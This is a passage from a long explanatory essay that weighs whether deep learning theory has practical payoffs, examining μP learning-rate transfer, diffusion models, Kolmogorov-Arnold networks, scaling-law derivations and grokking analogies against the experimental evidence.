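### Why wider networks need smaller learning rates

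Developers can afford to train their largest models only once, so they can't try several learning rates at full size. The best rate for a small model is usually wrong for a large one. The maximal update parameterization, or μP, is a set of rules for converting the small model's best rate into one for the large model.

Consider a hidden neuron with n inputs of size about 1. While the weights are random, the terms mostly cancel, as in the infinite-width calculations, so starting weights of size 1/√n keep their sum at about 1. The changes made by training add up instead. The Adam algorithm moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η, in whichever direction helps, so one step changes the neuron's total input by about

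η × n

With a learning rate of η = 0.01, the change is 1 for a neuron with 100 inputs and 100 for a neuron with 10,000. A change of 100 would swamp what the neuron had been computing. To keep the change at 1, the wider network needs a learning rate of 0.0001. This is the μP rule for hidden layers, which *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) gives as the base rate divided by the width.

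The rule differs for the embedding layer. Each token has its own list of embedding weights, so widening the network doesn't add terms to any sum there, and the learning rate needn't shrink. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) notes that μP therefore gives this layer a much larger rate than the usual set-up does. If the whole network shares a single rate, lowering it to suit the hidden layers also slows learning in the embedding layer.

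Greg Yang and Edward Hu derived the full set of rules in 2021 while studying feature learning in infinitely wide networks. They considered every way of scaling the starting weights and learning rates with width. Some made the network blow up and others stopped it from learning. The rest led either to the lazy limit, where features stay fixed, or to a limit where features change as much as possible without blowing up. μP is the scaling that gives this second limit. If a network has a sensible limit, a fairly wide version and a very wide one should behave alike and have similar best learning rates.

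### The test on GPT-3

Yang, Hu and colleagues at Microsoft and OpenAI tried this on a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), they searched for good settings on a model with 40 million weights, converted them with μP and trained the large model once. The search used 7% as much compute as the final training run. They also retrained the large model with OpenAI's original settings, to check that differences in the code didn't explain the result.

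| Test | New settings, 6.7 billion weights | Original settings, 6.7 billion weights | Published GPT-3, 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA, no worked examples | 73.5% | 70.8% | 72.5% |
| LAMBADA, several worked examples | 74.7% | 77.1% | 81.3% |
| HellaSwag, no worked examples | 72.0% | 66.7% | 70.9% |
| HellaSwag, several worked examples | 72.4% | 66.4% | 71.3% |

LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and HellaSwag tests whether it can pick the most plausible ending. Across all their tests, the new model was about as good as the published one with twice as many weights, though it did worse on LAMBADA when given several examples. The experiment shows that the original settings were poor and that a small search with μP found better ones, but not what another method would have found with the same 7%.

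Theorists have since extended the approach to depth. In most modern networks, each layer adds its output to a running total. The total grows as the square root of the depth if the contributions are unrelated and in proportion to the depth if they point in the same direction, so one can divide each contribution by either quantity. Simon and colleagues report that the two choices lead transformers to different solutions and that nobody yet knows which of the two large-depth limits matters more. According to *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026), learning rates seem to transfer when each contribution is divided by the depth, though the layers may then learn less varied features. Researchers disagree about whether learning rates transfer under other choices.

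Even for width, the rules don't always work. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory for language models, cites extensive experiments in which Lucas Lingle confirmed the transfer but found it sensitive to details of the network's design. According to *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), the benefit appears mainly early in training, and engineers have to adjust the weight decay to extend it. In *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026), particle physicists used μP for networks that replace slow calculations of collisions, and saw a clear instability when they carried the learning rate over to their largest networks. Simon and colleagues admit that the theory doesn't fully explain why transfer works at the widths people use. A formal proof has appeared only for networks without nonlinear functions.

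Researchers still use the rules in ordinary work. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026), for example, chose settings at a width of 48 and carried them to larger language models. When Meta released Llama 4 in 2025, it described a similar technique for setting each layer's learning rate and starting weights so that they transfer across width, depth and other dimensions. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi used a customized μP for its Falcon-H1 models the same year. These examples contradict the reviewer's report if "not useful" means that nobody uses such theory for language models. The report may still be true of the engineers the reviewer spoke to, and most leading companies don't publish how they choose these settings.

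### Whether a simple heuristic would have been enough

The reviewer accepts μP as a notable exception to the lack of applications, but says people could have found it by experiment or with a simple toy model. The second claim is correct. Calculating η × n takes a few lines, and *Tensor Programs V* contains a similar shortcut. *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (2026) starts from the same idea, that one training step should change a neuron's input by about the same amount at any width.

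This is a good objection to the long proofs in Yang's work but a poor one to physics-style reasoning, because physicists themselves recommend using a toy model with a rough estimate of how quantities grow. The reviewer similarly argues that the toy models of superposition have been more productive than all of deep learning theory. But physicists helped write the best-known paper on those models, and its method is closer to a physicist's than to a mathematician's.

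The history also suggests that the rule was harder to find than it looks in hindsight. Engineers had used the cancellation argument to choose starting weights since the 1990s, but they apparently didn't extend it to the training steps in a general way until theorists had studied infinitely wide networks and seen that the usual scaling stops features from changing. Once they knew from this limit what to hold constant, the arithmetic was easy.

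Experiment is the stronger alternative to theory for choosing training settings. Porian and colleagues found the best learning rate and batch size for a series of small models, fitted power laws to them and extrapolated, without any theory of width. The settings of Llama 3 also suggest that different methods can lead to similar choices. Its 8-billion-weight version has a width of 4,096 and used a peak learning rate of 0.0003, while the 405-billion-weight version is four times as wide and used 0.00008. Scaling the learning rate in inverse proportion to width would give 0.000075. The published numbers don't show whether Meta's engineers arrived at 0.00008 by theory, trial or chance.

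A large 2024 study, cited in *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers*, also weakens the claim that μP is uniquely right. The study questioned the assumption that changes to the weights always line up with the inputs, and it derived different rules that did no worse than μP in practice. The calculation of η × n relies on the same assumption, so both the heuristic and the theory are less secure than they look.

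A few days after the first review, its author partly withdrew it in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. The author had thought μP was one brilliant person's achievement, but then learned that it grew out of earlier work at Google on how signals pass through wide random networks. That work used mean-field theory, in which physicists replace the many forces on a particle with their average. The author now credits this tradition with cumulative progress and with predictions that have been confirmed in practice, but still describes μP as the main or only concrete application of deep learning theory.

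Simon and colleagues could also cite a smaller example, the rule for adjusting the learning rate to the batch size. In 2017 engineers at Facebook reported that when they doubled the batch size, they could also double the learning rate. Theorists explained this by treating the randomness of small batches as physicists treat the jostling of a particle in a fluid. They then extended the rule to Adam, another training algorithm, arguing that its learning rate should grow only as the square root of the batch size.

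### Diffusion models and the physics of spreading ink

Two of the physicists behind the earlier work on wide random networks, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and Surya Ganguli, also helped invent diffusion models, which now generate images and video. In 2015 they published *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* with Eric Weiss and Niru Maheswaranathan. Non-equilibrium thermodynamics is the study of systems that are still changing, such as a drop of ink spreading through water.

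Their method destroys an image gradually and trains a network to reverse the damage. Each step shrinks the value x of every pixel slightly and adds a little random noise ε:

new x = √(1 − β) x + √β ε

If the pixels and the noise both have a variance of 1, the result has a variance of (1 − β) + β = 1, so the values neither grow nor fade overall. With β = 0.01, each step keeps 99.5% of the remaining signal. After 1,000 steps, only 0.7% of the original signal is left, and the picture is practically pure noise. To make a new picture, the network starts from fresh noise and undoes the steps one by one.

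The steps have to be small because many different pictures could have led to the same noise, and a network that tried to recover the picture in one step would produce a blurred average of them. Mathematicians had proved that when a step is very small, the reverse step has the same form as the forward one, a bell curve around some average, so the network only has to predict that average. The team also adapted a result from thermodynamics about the work it takes to push a system out of equilibrium. They used it to calculate a lower bound on the probability the model gives to real images, and training raises this bound.

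The first diffusion models produced small, unimpressive pictures, and other image generators got most of the attention for five years. In 2020 Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel at Berkeley made diffusion competitive. They used a much better network, whose basic design came from medical imaging, and trained it to predict the noise instead of the cleaned-up picture. They also simplified the loss by dropping the weights that the theory assigned to different steps, which made the network concentrate on the noisier, harder ones. On a standard collection of small photographs, training on the exact theoretical bound scored 13.5 for image quality, where lower is better, while training on the simplified loss scored 3.2. The simplified version was slightly worse by the theory's own measure, the bound on probability. By 2022, other engineers had added ways to steer the process with a text prompt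 and had moved it to a compressed version of the picture, which required much less computation.

The original idea here clearly came from physics, and it led to a new kind of network, whereas μP only improves the settings of existing ones. It's less clear that physics was necessary. In 2019 Yang Song and Stefano Ermon at Stanford developed a very similar method from score matching, a statistical technique for learning which changes would make a noisy image more probable. Statisticians had known since 2011 that a network trained to remove noise learns this automatically. But Song and Ermon generated images with Langevin dynamics, an equation that a physicist had introduced in 1908 for particles in a fluid, so their method also relied on physics. Theorists later showed that the two methods are versions of the same continuous process.

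### Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

The most publicized recent attempt by physicists to redesign the network itself has been less successful. In April 2024, Ziming Liu, Max Tegmark, James Halverson and others proposed the Kolmogorov-Arnold network, or KAN. Each connection in a KAN has its own adjustable curve instead of a weight, and the neurons only add up the results, without the fixed nonlinear function that ordinary neurons apply.

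The name comes from Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold, who proved in the 1950s that any continuous function of several variables on a bounded region can be built from addition and continuous functions of one variable. For example, two positive numbers can be multiplied using logarithms, one addition and an exponential, since xy = exp(ln x + ln y). A KAN can learn the logarithms on its first set of connections and the exponential on its second, and a person can then read the formula off the curves. The theorem itself is of limited help because the curves it requires can be too jagged for any network to learn. Two researchers at MIT made this objection in 1989 and called the theorem irrelevant to neural networks. Liu and his colleagues answered it by using smooth curves and allowing more layers than the theorem needs.

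On one equation from physics, a KAN with about 100 parameters (adjustable numbers) was 100 times as accurate as an ordinary network with about 10,000. But the researchers tested KANs mostly on small problems from science and mathematics, and they acknowledged that a KAN usually trained about ten times as slowly as an ordinary network with the same number of parameters.

Three months later, Runpeng Yu, Weihao Yu and Xinchao Wang of the National University of Singapore published *KAN or MLP: A Fairer Comparison*. They gave both kinds of network the same number of parameters or amount of computation, and tested them on images, sound, text, ordinary machine learning tasks and symbolic formulas. KANs did better only on the formulas. The researchers then gave ordinary neurons the same kind of adjustable curve, and those networks matched or beat the KANs on formulas too. So the advantage came from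 the curves rather than from moving them to the connections. Another team compared the two designs on differential equations and found that the original KANs were less accurate and less efficient. A modified version did about as well as ordinary networks but sometimes failed to train, depending on the random starting weights.

KANs may still be useful to scientists who want a formula they can read, which was one of the original aims, but they failed a fair test as a replacement for ordinary networks. The first tests show a risk of toy problems. They used smooth functions with short formulas, on which a network made of smooth curves is bound to do well, but photographs and sentences have no such formulas. The case also supports the pragmatists' demand for strong comparisons at the start, because the decisive experiment took only a few months.

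### What would settle the question

The transformer, the most important recent change in network design, came from engineers at Google who were working on translation. Roberts told Sequoia Capital that the transformer was a good idea partly because it suited the hardware of the time, which no theory of learning would have predicted. The critics are right that the field has few applications for so many papers. Those few can still matter if they save a lot of computation, but nobody has measured how much they save.

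A useful experiment would be a contest in which several teams get the same small budget to choose settings for a model much larger than any they could train during the search. One team would use μP, another would fit power laws to small models as Porian and colleagues did, and a third would rely on experience. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* calls for ways to measure how well settings transfer so that such methods can be compared, and warns that details such as warmup can determine whether they transfer at all.

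The contest should include a new kind of network, because theory ought to have its largest advantage there. When the design changes, engineers have to measure fitted rules again, but they can redo a derivation on paper. The theory would be worth learning if μP or a successor gave good settings for the new design at the first attempt and the fitted rules needed many more training runs to match it. If the fitted rules did as well for the same money, engineers would have little reason to learn the theory.

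Companies could supply the other missing evidence by publishing where their settings came from. Meta described its method for Llama 4 in a paragraph of an announcement, which included no derivation or comparison. A record of which rules a company tried, which it kept and how much computation they saved would be stronger evidence than the theorists' list of successes or the reviewer's conversations with engineers.

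## Whether the equations predict results before the experiment

If theorists could supply good settings for a new network design on the first attempt, they would have predicted something nobody had measured. *Quick Paper Review* criticizes learning mechanics for having mainly served to "retrodict known empirical phenomena." Simon and colleagues list "predictive" among seven requirements for their theory, but they define it as making claims that simple, repeatable measurements support. An explanation worked out after the experiment can meet that standard.

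Even an honest theorist who knows the answer can keep adjusting the assumptions until the derivation produces it. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet should be, and astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that spot. He later explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit with another unseen planet, Vulcan, which does not exist. Einstein accounted for the same anomaly in 1915, more than fifty years after its discovery. Physicists were still impressed, because general relativity gave the right number without any constant that Einstein could adjust. So it matters both whether a prediction came before the result and how much the theorist could adjust in making it.

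### The dimension of the data

Researchers found the exponents in scaling laws by fitting curves to measurements, so deriving them from something else would be an advance. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, tried to derive the exponent for model size from the number of independent ways in which the data vary. Photographs of a clock whose two hands move independently have thousands of pixels but only two dimensions in this sense.

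Suppose a network divides a d-dimensional space of data into N cells and approximates the correct output by a straight-line function in each. The width s of a cell is then proportional to N^(−1/d). The error of a straight-line approximation grows as s², and the loss is the square of the error, so

L ∝ s⁴ ∝ N^(−4/d)

In two dimensions, quadrupling the number of weights halves the width of the cells and cuts the loss to a sixteenth. In 50 dimensions, halving the width takes about 10¹⁵ times as many weights, which would explain why language models improve so slowly with size.

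The theory would be circular without a separate measurement of d. To get one, Sharma and Kaplan recorded the activity of the last hidden layer for many inputs, treated each input's activity as a point, and compared each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for a fraction 2^(−d) of the points, which is a quarter in two dimensions and about one in a thousand in ten dimensions.

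They first trained networks to imitate other, randomly generated networks with 2 to 19 inputs. As the theory predicted, the measured exponent was almost equal to four divided by the measured dimension. The theory also correctly predicted that replacing the squared error with the error to the power p would change the exponent to 2p/d. Its prediction also held when the target was the sum of two functions with three separate inputs each. The measured dimension was then about six, but the exponent stayed at the value for three, because a network can learn the two parts separately. A simple image classifier fitted the theory quite well too.

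Language models fit the theory less well. The exponent of 0.076 for model size requires a dimension of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured more than 90 in a version of GPT-2 with 117 million weights. A dimension of 90 gives an exponent of 0.044, so ten times as many weights would reduce the loss by 10% instead of 16%. This doesn't contradict the theory outright, because 4/d is a lower limit on the exponent when the data have special structure. The method for measuring d is also unreliable above about 20 dimensions. One early layer gave a dimension between 50 and 80, a range that includes the required 53, but Sharma and Kaplan had no good reason to prefer that layer and did not count it.

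Other theorists looked for the power law in the data. In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) solved a model in which a power law in the statistics of the data produces a power law in the loss, and the loss levels off where the power law in the data ends. A power law in the data can't be the only source of scaling laws, because a 2026 study found power-law scaling on random walks, which contain no explicit power law (cited in Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026, *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*).

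### Crowded directions

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) use a slightly modified version of the toy model of superposition to derive a scaling exponent that hardly depends on the data. When a network stores more features than it has dimensions, the features' directions have to overlap. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of a unit vector's components along m perpendicular axes add up to 1, so their average is 1/m. The interference between two typical features is therefore about 1/m, and so is the loss it causes. Doubling the network's width, m, halves this part of the loss.

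If the network stores only the most common features, the exponent does depend on how quickly the features' frequencies fall, so Liu and colleagues had to check which case applies to language models. In four families of openly available models with about 100 million to 70 billion weights, they found that the output layer represents all its tokens in overlapping directions, and that the squared overlaps fall roughly as 1/m. The part of the loss that depends on size fell as 1/m^(0.91 ± 0.04). They inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 for the Chinchilla models.

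The predicted exponent of 1 comes from geometry and has no constant to fit, although the data were public before anyone derived the prediction. The measured exponent of 0.91 is more than two standard errors below that, so the theory is close but not exact. The toy model also has no counterpart to a transformer's depth. Liu and colleagues assume that the loss due to limited depth falls about as fast as the loss due to limited width, and they acknowledge that they can't predict the exponent for the total number of weights. To compare their result with Chinchilla, they used the observed relation between weights and width in those models, where the number of weights grows as the width to the power 2.52. That power depends on how engineers chose to shape the models, and other choices would give a different one.

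The equations make two predictions that experiments could contradict. Training methods that encourage superposition should let smaller models match larger ones, and scaling should follow a different rule above 70 billion weights, where developers have enlarged models mostly by adding layers.

The two theories also concern different numbers. The exponent of 0.076 comes from a formula in which the loss falls towards zero. Hoffmann and colleagues subtracted a floor to account for the unpredictability of text and got an exponent of about 0.35 for model size. Sharma and Kaplan's derivation is about the loss above the floor, so 0.35 seems the fairer number to test it against. That exponent would require a dimension of only 11, which makes the mismatch with GPT-2 much worse.

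### How far back a model can look

Cagnetta and colleagues study how the loss falls as the amount of training text grows, rather than the number of weights. They assume that a model trained on P tokens can use earlier words only up to some distance n*, because the statistical links between more distant words are too weak to detect from P tokens.

The strength of the link between two tokens n places apart falls as n^(−β). Random noise in an estimate from P tokens is about P^(−1/2), so the farthest detectable link is where the two are equal:

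n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

Knowing more of the preceding text makes the next token easier to predict. The remaining uncertainty, above its floor, falls as n^(−γ). If the model quickly learns to use everything within reach, its loss above the floor falls as (n*)^(−γ), which gives

L − floor ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

In TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that earlier language models wrote, β is 0.88 and γ is 0.325. A model therefore needs 2^1.76, or about 3.4, times as much text to use context from twice as far back, and the predicted exponent is 0.325/1.76, or about 0.185. The same calculation gives 0.141 for WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

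| Source | What the loss depends on | Predicted exponent | Measured exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and Kaplan | Weights, GPT-2 | At least 0.044 | 0.076 |
| Liu and colleagues | Width, four model families | 1 | 0.87 to 0.95 |
| Cagnetta and colleagues | Training text, TinyStories | 0.172 to 0.198 | 0.177 to 0.195 |
| Cagnetta and colleagues | Training text, WikiText | 0.116 to 0.166 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

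The measured range for TinyStories comes from the first five points of the learning curve. With twelve points, it drops to 0.149–0.175. Cagnetta and colleagues expect such a drop when n* approaches the longest passage a model can process, and the curve then stops following the formula.

The theory also predicts that the learning curves for different context lengths will coincide once the loss is rescaled by n^γ and the amount of text by n^(2β). They did for GPT-2-style transformers on both datasets. For a Llama-style model, the curves coincided best with a β of about 0.65, well below the measured value. That β would imply an exponent of 0.25, but the model's overall loss still agreed with an exponent of 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain this discrepancy.

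This is the best of the three derivations for language models, because it predicts different exponents for two kinds of text from properties of the text. But γ is not fully independent of the experiment. Counting how often every long sequence occurs is impossible, so the researchers estimated γ from trained language models by measuring how the loss falls as a model is given more context. This is different from measuring how the loss falls with more training text, and other kinds of model gave similar values, but the estimate for WikiText uses only three data points. Whether models learn quickly within their reach, as the derivation assumes, also depends on the network, and the researchers checked this on the same models. Their tests involve a reach of a few tens of tokens, while leading models train on trillions of tokens and process passages of more than 100,000.

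### A formula for individual images

An exponent is a single number, and several theories can predict it approximately. Kamb and Ganguli (2024) tried to predict entire images in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, which gives a theory far more chances to fail. Kamb is one of Simon's co-authors.

A diffusion model that removed noise perfectly could only reproduce its training images. Its best guess at the original image is an average of all the training images, weighted by how well each fits the noisy image, and as the noise fades, all the weight shifts to one image. Real diffusion models produce new images, so they must depart from the perfect solution in some useful way.

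Kamb and Ganguli suggested two reasons, both due to convolution. Each pixel's value depends only on a small patch around it, and the network applies the same rule everywhere, so a pixel doesn't know where in the picture it is. They then derived the best possible way to remove noise under these two restrictions. The estimate for a pixel with surrounding patch x is

Σ wᵢcᵢ, with wᵢ ∝ exp(−|x − apᵢ|²/2v)

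Here pᵢ runs over every patch at every position in the training images, cᵢ is the central pixel of pᵢ, v is the variance of the noise, and a is the factor by which the noising process has shrunk the image. The weights wᵢ add up to 1. The formula needs only the training images and the patch size, so it involves no training.

The simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and patches of three by three pixels. When the noise is gone, each pixel must have the majority colour of the patch centred on it. Vertical stripes two pixels wide are allowed, since six of the nine pixels in each pixel's patch share its colour, but stripes one pixel wide are not. Two training images can therefore produce a huge number of new ones, each a mosaic of patches from the originals.

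Kamb and Ganguli trained small convolutional networks on four standard image datasets. They gave each network and the formula the same 100 samples of noise and compared the resulting images pixel by pixel. The table gives the median share of the variation in a network's pixels that the formula explains. The last column is for a perfect model, which only reproduces training images.

| Training images | Network | Formula | Perfect model |
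|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Convolutional | 94% | 61% |
| Clothing | Convolutional | 94% | 68% |
| Photographs in ten classes | Convolutional | 95% | 42% |
| Faces | Convolutional | 96% | 47% |
| Photographs in ten classes | With attention | 77% | 48% |

The formula even reproduced the networks' mistakes. Networks trained on pictures of clothing sometimes generated trousers with three legs, and the formula often produced the same extra leg from the same noise. Late in the process, each pixel depends only on others within a few pixels, so the two sides of a garment form separately and can end up with the wrong number of legs between them.

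The patch sizes, however, came from the trained networks. The patches shrink during the process, and Kamb and Ganguli chose the size at each step that best matched a network's behaviour on a separate set of examples. They have no way to calculate it in advance. They fitted only a short list of patch sizes, while the formula has to predict 3,072 numbers for each small colour photograph. The formula does predict new images, but it depends on a prior measurement of the network. They also had some choice of formula. For one network trained on faces, a version that takes each pixel's position into account worked better, at 90% instead of 85%.

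Attention breaks the first assumption because it lets distant parts of a picture influence each other. For the network with attention, Kamb and Ganguli reused the patch sizes from a convolutional network, so the 77% comes from a stricter test than the other figures. In the largest group of examples, the network seemed to have formed a recognizable object from the formula's mosaic. Kamb and Ganguli have no theory of how attention does this, and most image generators now use attention.

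### Whether the explanation is convolution

A formula can predict a network's output well even if the explanation behind it is wrong. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue that the small patches come from the images and not from convolution. Nearby pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated and distant ones much less, so even the best linear method of removing noise relies mainly on nearby pixels. On specialized collections of images, it relies on regions that look very different. The paper's formula, based on these correlations, matches trained networks better than earlier formulas that used hand-chosen patches.

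The evidence is mixed. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, whose method also builds images from local patches, notes that differently designed models trained on the same data tend to produce similar images. That favours Lukoianov and colleagues. But when Kamb and Ganguli trained two convolutional designs on the same faces, one produced more structured faces than the other, which should not happen if the data alone determine the result.

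Bechara, Neogi and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion*. They fixed the patch size in advance by building networks that could see only a patch of that size, and used images whose pixels take a few possible values. Noise replaces some of the pixels with random values. Their formula gives each training patch a weight, which is divided by a factor for every pixel that differs from the noisy patch. The factor depends only on the noise. With two possible values and half the pixels replaced at random, a pixel keeps its value with probability 0.75 and changes with probability 0.25, so the factor is 3. A training patch that differs in two pixels therefore counts a ninth as much as an exact match.

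This formula has no fitted parameters. On black-and-white digits with 5×5-pixel patches, it agreed with the trained network about a pixel's most likely value 99% of the time. On photographs with eight possible values per pixel, agreement fell from 92% for 3×3 patches to 82% for 7×7 patches. There are 134 million possible 3×3 patches but about 10⁴⁴ possible 7×7 patches, and 5,000 training images contain only a few million patches. The network therefore has to extrapolate to patches the training images don't contain, and the formula doesn't describe how it does this.

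Bechara and colleagues also studied noise that hides pixels instead of changing them. The exact formula failed badly on this noise for larger patches, so they replaced the factor with a constant fitted to each network. The match improved greatly, but the fitted formula describes the networks' results rather than predicting them.

### A fractal in a transformer

In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), Adam Shai, Paul Riechers and their colleagues used computational mechanics to make a prediction about the inside of a network. Computational mechanics is a theory of optimal prediction that the physicist James Crutchfield and others have developed since the 1980s.

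Imagine a machine with three hidden states, 1, 2 and 3. At each step it stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then prints a letter, A, B or C. In state 1 it prints A with probability 0.85 and each of the other letters with probability 0.075, and states 2 and 3 favour B and C in the same way. An observer who sees only the letters can't know the state but can work out how likely each one is.

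Before the first letter, each state has a probability of 1/3. After an A, Bayes's rule changes the probabilities to 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. Suppose the next letter is B. The machine may have changed state before printing it, so the observer first updates the probabilities to 0.7725, 0.11375 and 0.11375. The observer then multiplies these by the chances of printing B in each state (0.075, 0.85 and 0.075) and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the last row of the table.

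| Letters seen | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |

Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. Each letter moves every point in the triangle into a smaller, distorted copy of the triangle near one corner. The next letter does the same to that copy, and so on. The points for all possible sequences therefore form a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller versions of itself at every scale.

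Shai and colleagues calculated this fractal from the rules of one such machine. They then trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next letter, without giving it the hidden states. The network's last layer produced 64 numbers for each letter. They searched for a flat projection of these numbers that would match the calculated points. The fractal appeared in the projection and became sharper as training went on.

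The projection was fitted, with a constant for each of the 64 numbers in each direction. But a projection can only rotate, stretch and flatten a cloud of points. A few hundred constants could not arrange 59,049 unrelated points, one for each possible sequence of ten letters, into a fractal.

One objection is that the result was inevitable, because in this machine the chances of the next letter determine the probabilities of the hidden states, so a network that predicts well must contain the same information in some form. Shai and colleagues addressed this with a second machine, which prints two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. In this machine, many situations have the same odds for the next bit but different odds for later ones. Distances between the network's activity patterns closely matched distances between the calculated beliefs, with an R² of 0.95, compared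 with 0.31 for distances between next-bit predictions. But the match required activity from all the layers together, because the last layer alone had lost some of the distinctions.

The theory applies to any optimal predictor, so it doesn't explain how a transformer does the calculation. An observer updates beliefs one letter at a time, while attention processes all earlier letters at once. In 2025 Mateusz Piotrowski and colleagues adapted the equations to this restriction for single-layer transformers. In the machine above, the influence of an old letter fades by a factor of 0.85 per step, because the hidden state's dependence on its past weakens at that rate. Piotrowski's team predicted that attention to earlier letters would fade at the corresponding rate, and found that it did. They also predicted the distorted version of the fractal that one layer can produce.

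Another 2025 study, by Riechers and colleagues, used sequences that no classical machine with finitely many hidden states can generate but that a small quantum model can describe. Transformers and recurrent networks both learned the geometry of the quantum description. This is a good example of universality, since the two designs process sequences very differently.

In 2026 Shai's group compared two predictions about how networks represent data from several independent machines. With five machines of three states each, a network that tracked every combination of states would need 242 dimensions, while one that tracked each machine separately would need only ten. The networks learned separate representations, and early in training they tended toward them even when the machines were not quite independent and separating them lost some accuracy. This test is stronger than the original because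 the researchers had worked out what both alternatives implied, and the results could have contradicted either one.

Shai's group has the best record of the four lines of work at predicting results before the experiment, but it wrote the rules that generated its data, an advantage the other theorists mostly lacked. Nobody has such rules for English, so nobody can calculate the corresponding shape for ordinary text.

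### Freezing or glass

Physicists have also tried to explain grokking, which was already well known when they began. In 2023 Noa Rubin, Inbar Seroussi and Zohar Ringel described it as a first-order phase transition, like the freezing of water. They analysed two-layer networks trained with added noise until they reach equilibrium. With few training examples, all the neurons' weights follow one bell curve. Past a certain number of examples, some neurons specialize in the pattern behind the data while the rest stay as they were, much as ice and water coexist at the freezing point.

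Very pure water can stay liquid well below 0 °C, because a small crystal has to form before the rest can freeze, and small crystals tend to melt. Similarly, a network could be stuck with a memorized solution because it has to pass through unlikely intermediate states to reach a solution that generalizes. If those states were e²⁰ times rarer, a network changing at random would need about 500 million times as long to pass through them.

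Xiaotian Zhang and colleagues looked for such a barrier in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (2025). They treated the training loss as an energy and estimated the entropy, which is the logarithm of the number of weight settings that produce a given combination of training loss and accuracy on unseen examples. A barrier would appear as a dip in entropy between the settings that memorize and those that generalize. They found no dip in transformers trained on arithmetic, and settings that generalize far outnumbered those that only memorize.

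They compared grokking to glass instead. Molten glass that cools quickly gets stuck in a disordered arrangement and then settles extremely slowly, without crossing any single barrier. On this view, the network memorizes because training lowers the loss too fast, and then drifts towards the more common kind of solution.

The two studies do not strictly contradict each other, because Rubin and colleagues calculated how the equilibrium changes with the number of examples in two-layer networks, while Zhang and colleagues studied transformers far from equilibrium. But both groups use their analogy to explain the same delay, and the analogies imply different timing. If networks must cross a barrier by chance, identical networks with different random noise should start to generalize at widely varying times, and those times should depend exponentially on the barrier's height. If networks settle slowly,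 the delays should be more similar and depend on how quickly training lowered the loss.

The evidence favours gradual settling, at least in small networks. Nanda and colleagues' transformer came to rely on its key frequencies gradually. Liu found that the delay was inversely related to the weight decay, which also looks more like a steady drift than a chance escape. However, Zhang and colleagues used a special training method to find solutions that generalize with large weights and without any delay. These solutions are counterexamples to the idea that grokking always consists of the weights shrinking to the right size, although Liu's prediction still holds for the networks he tested.

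No one has yet used either analogy to predict when a new network will grok. Physicists know so many kinds of transition that one of them will probably resemble almost any sudden change. To choose between the two analogies, someone would have to measure the entropy and the spread of delays over many runs of the same network.

### A bend in the learning curve

The criticism that the equations only explain results after the fact is too sweeping, given the fractal and image results. It is much fairer for language models, where the theorists knew roughly what exponents to expect. Even a correct exponent would be of limited use if engineers could get the same number by training a few small models and extrapolating. A decisive experiment has to test a case where the theory's prediction differs from the extrapolation.

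Cagnetta and colleagues found that the links between words in WikiText follow one power law up to a distance of about 32 tokens and a different one beyond it. Their models were trained on too little text to use the longer links, so the researchers applied only the first power law. Their work implies that with enough text, a model should use links beyond 32 tokens, and the slope of its learning curve should change. If β dropped from 0.94 to 0.6, for example, and γ stayed the same, the curve's exponent would rise from 0.141 to 0.22. Ten times as much text would then reduce the loss above its floor by 40% instead of 28%.

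Theorists could measure both parts of the curve of correlations in a much larger collection of encyclopedia articles. They would have to estimate γ without using the models under test, perhaps from how well the text compresses, as earlier researchers have done. Before anyone trained the larger models, they would publish the amount of text at which the loss should bend, the new slope and the margin of error. A second team would publish a forecast based only on the smaller models, a straight line on a logarithmic plot. If the loss bent where the theorists predicted and by as much, they would have predicted something that engineers could not have found by extending a curve. If the loss followed the straight line, the theory would be wrong about what limits these models.

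## Whether exact structure is found in large models

The networks with the clearest formulas are small and learned tasks with exact answers, such as adding on a clock face. Language models learn from text, where very little is exact, so researchers looking for formulas in them have started with the parts of language closest to mathematics, such as numbers, dates and distances. Most of the language models they have studied have fewer than ten billion weights, many more than a toy network but far fewer than the largest systems.

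### Numbers on a helix

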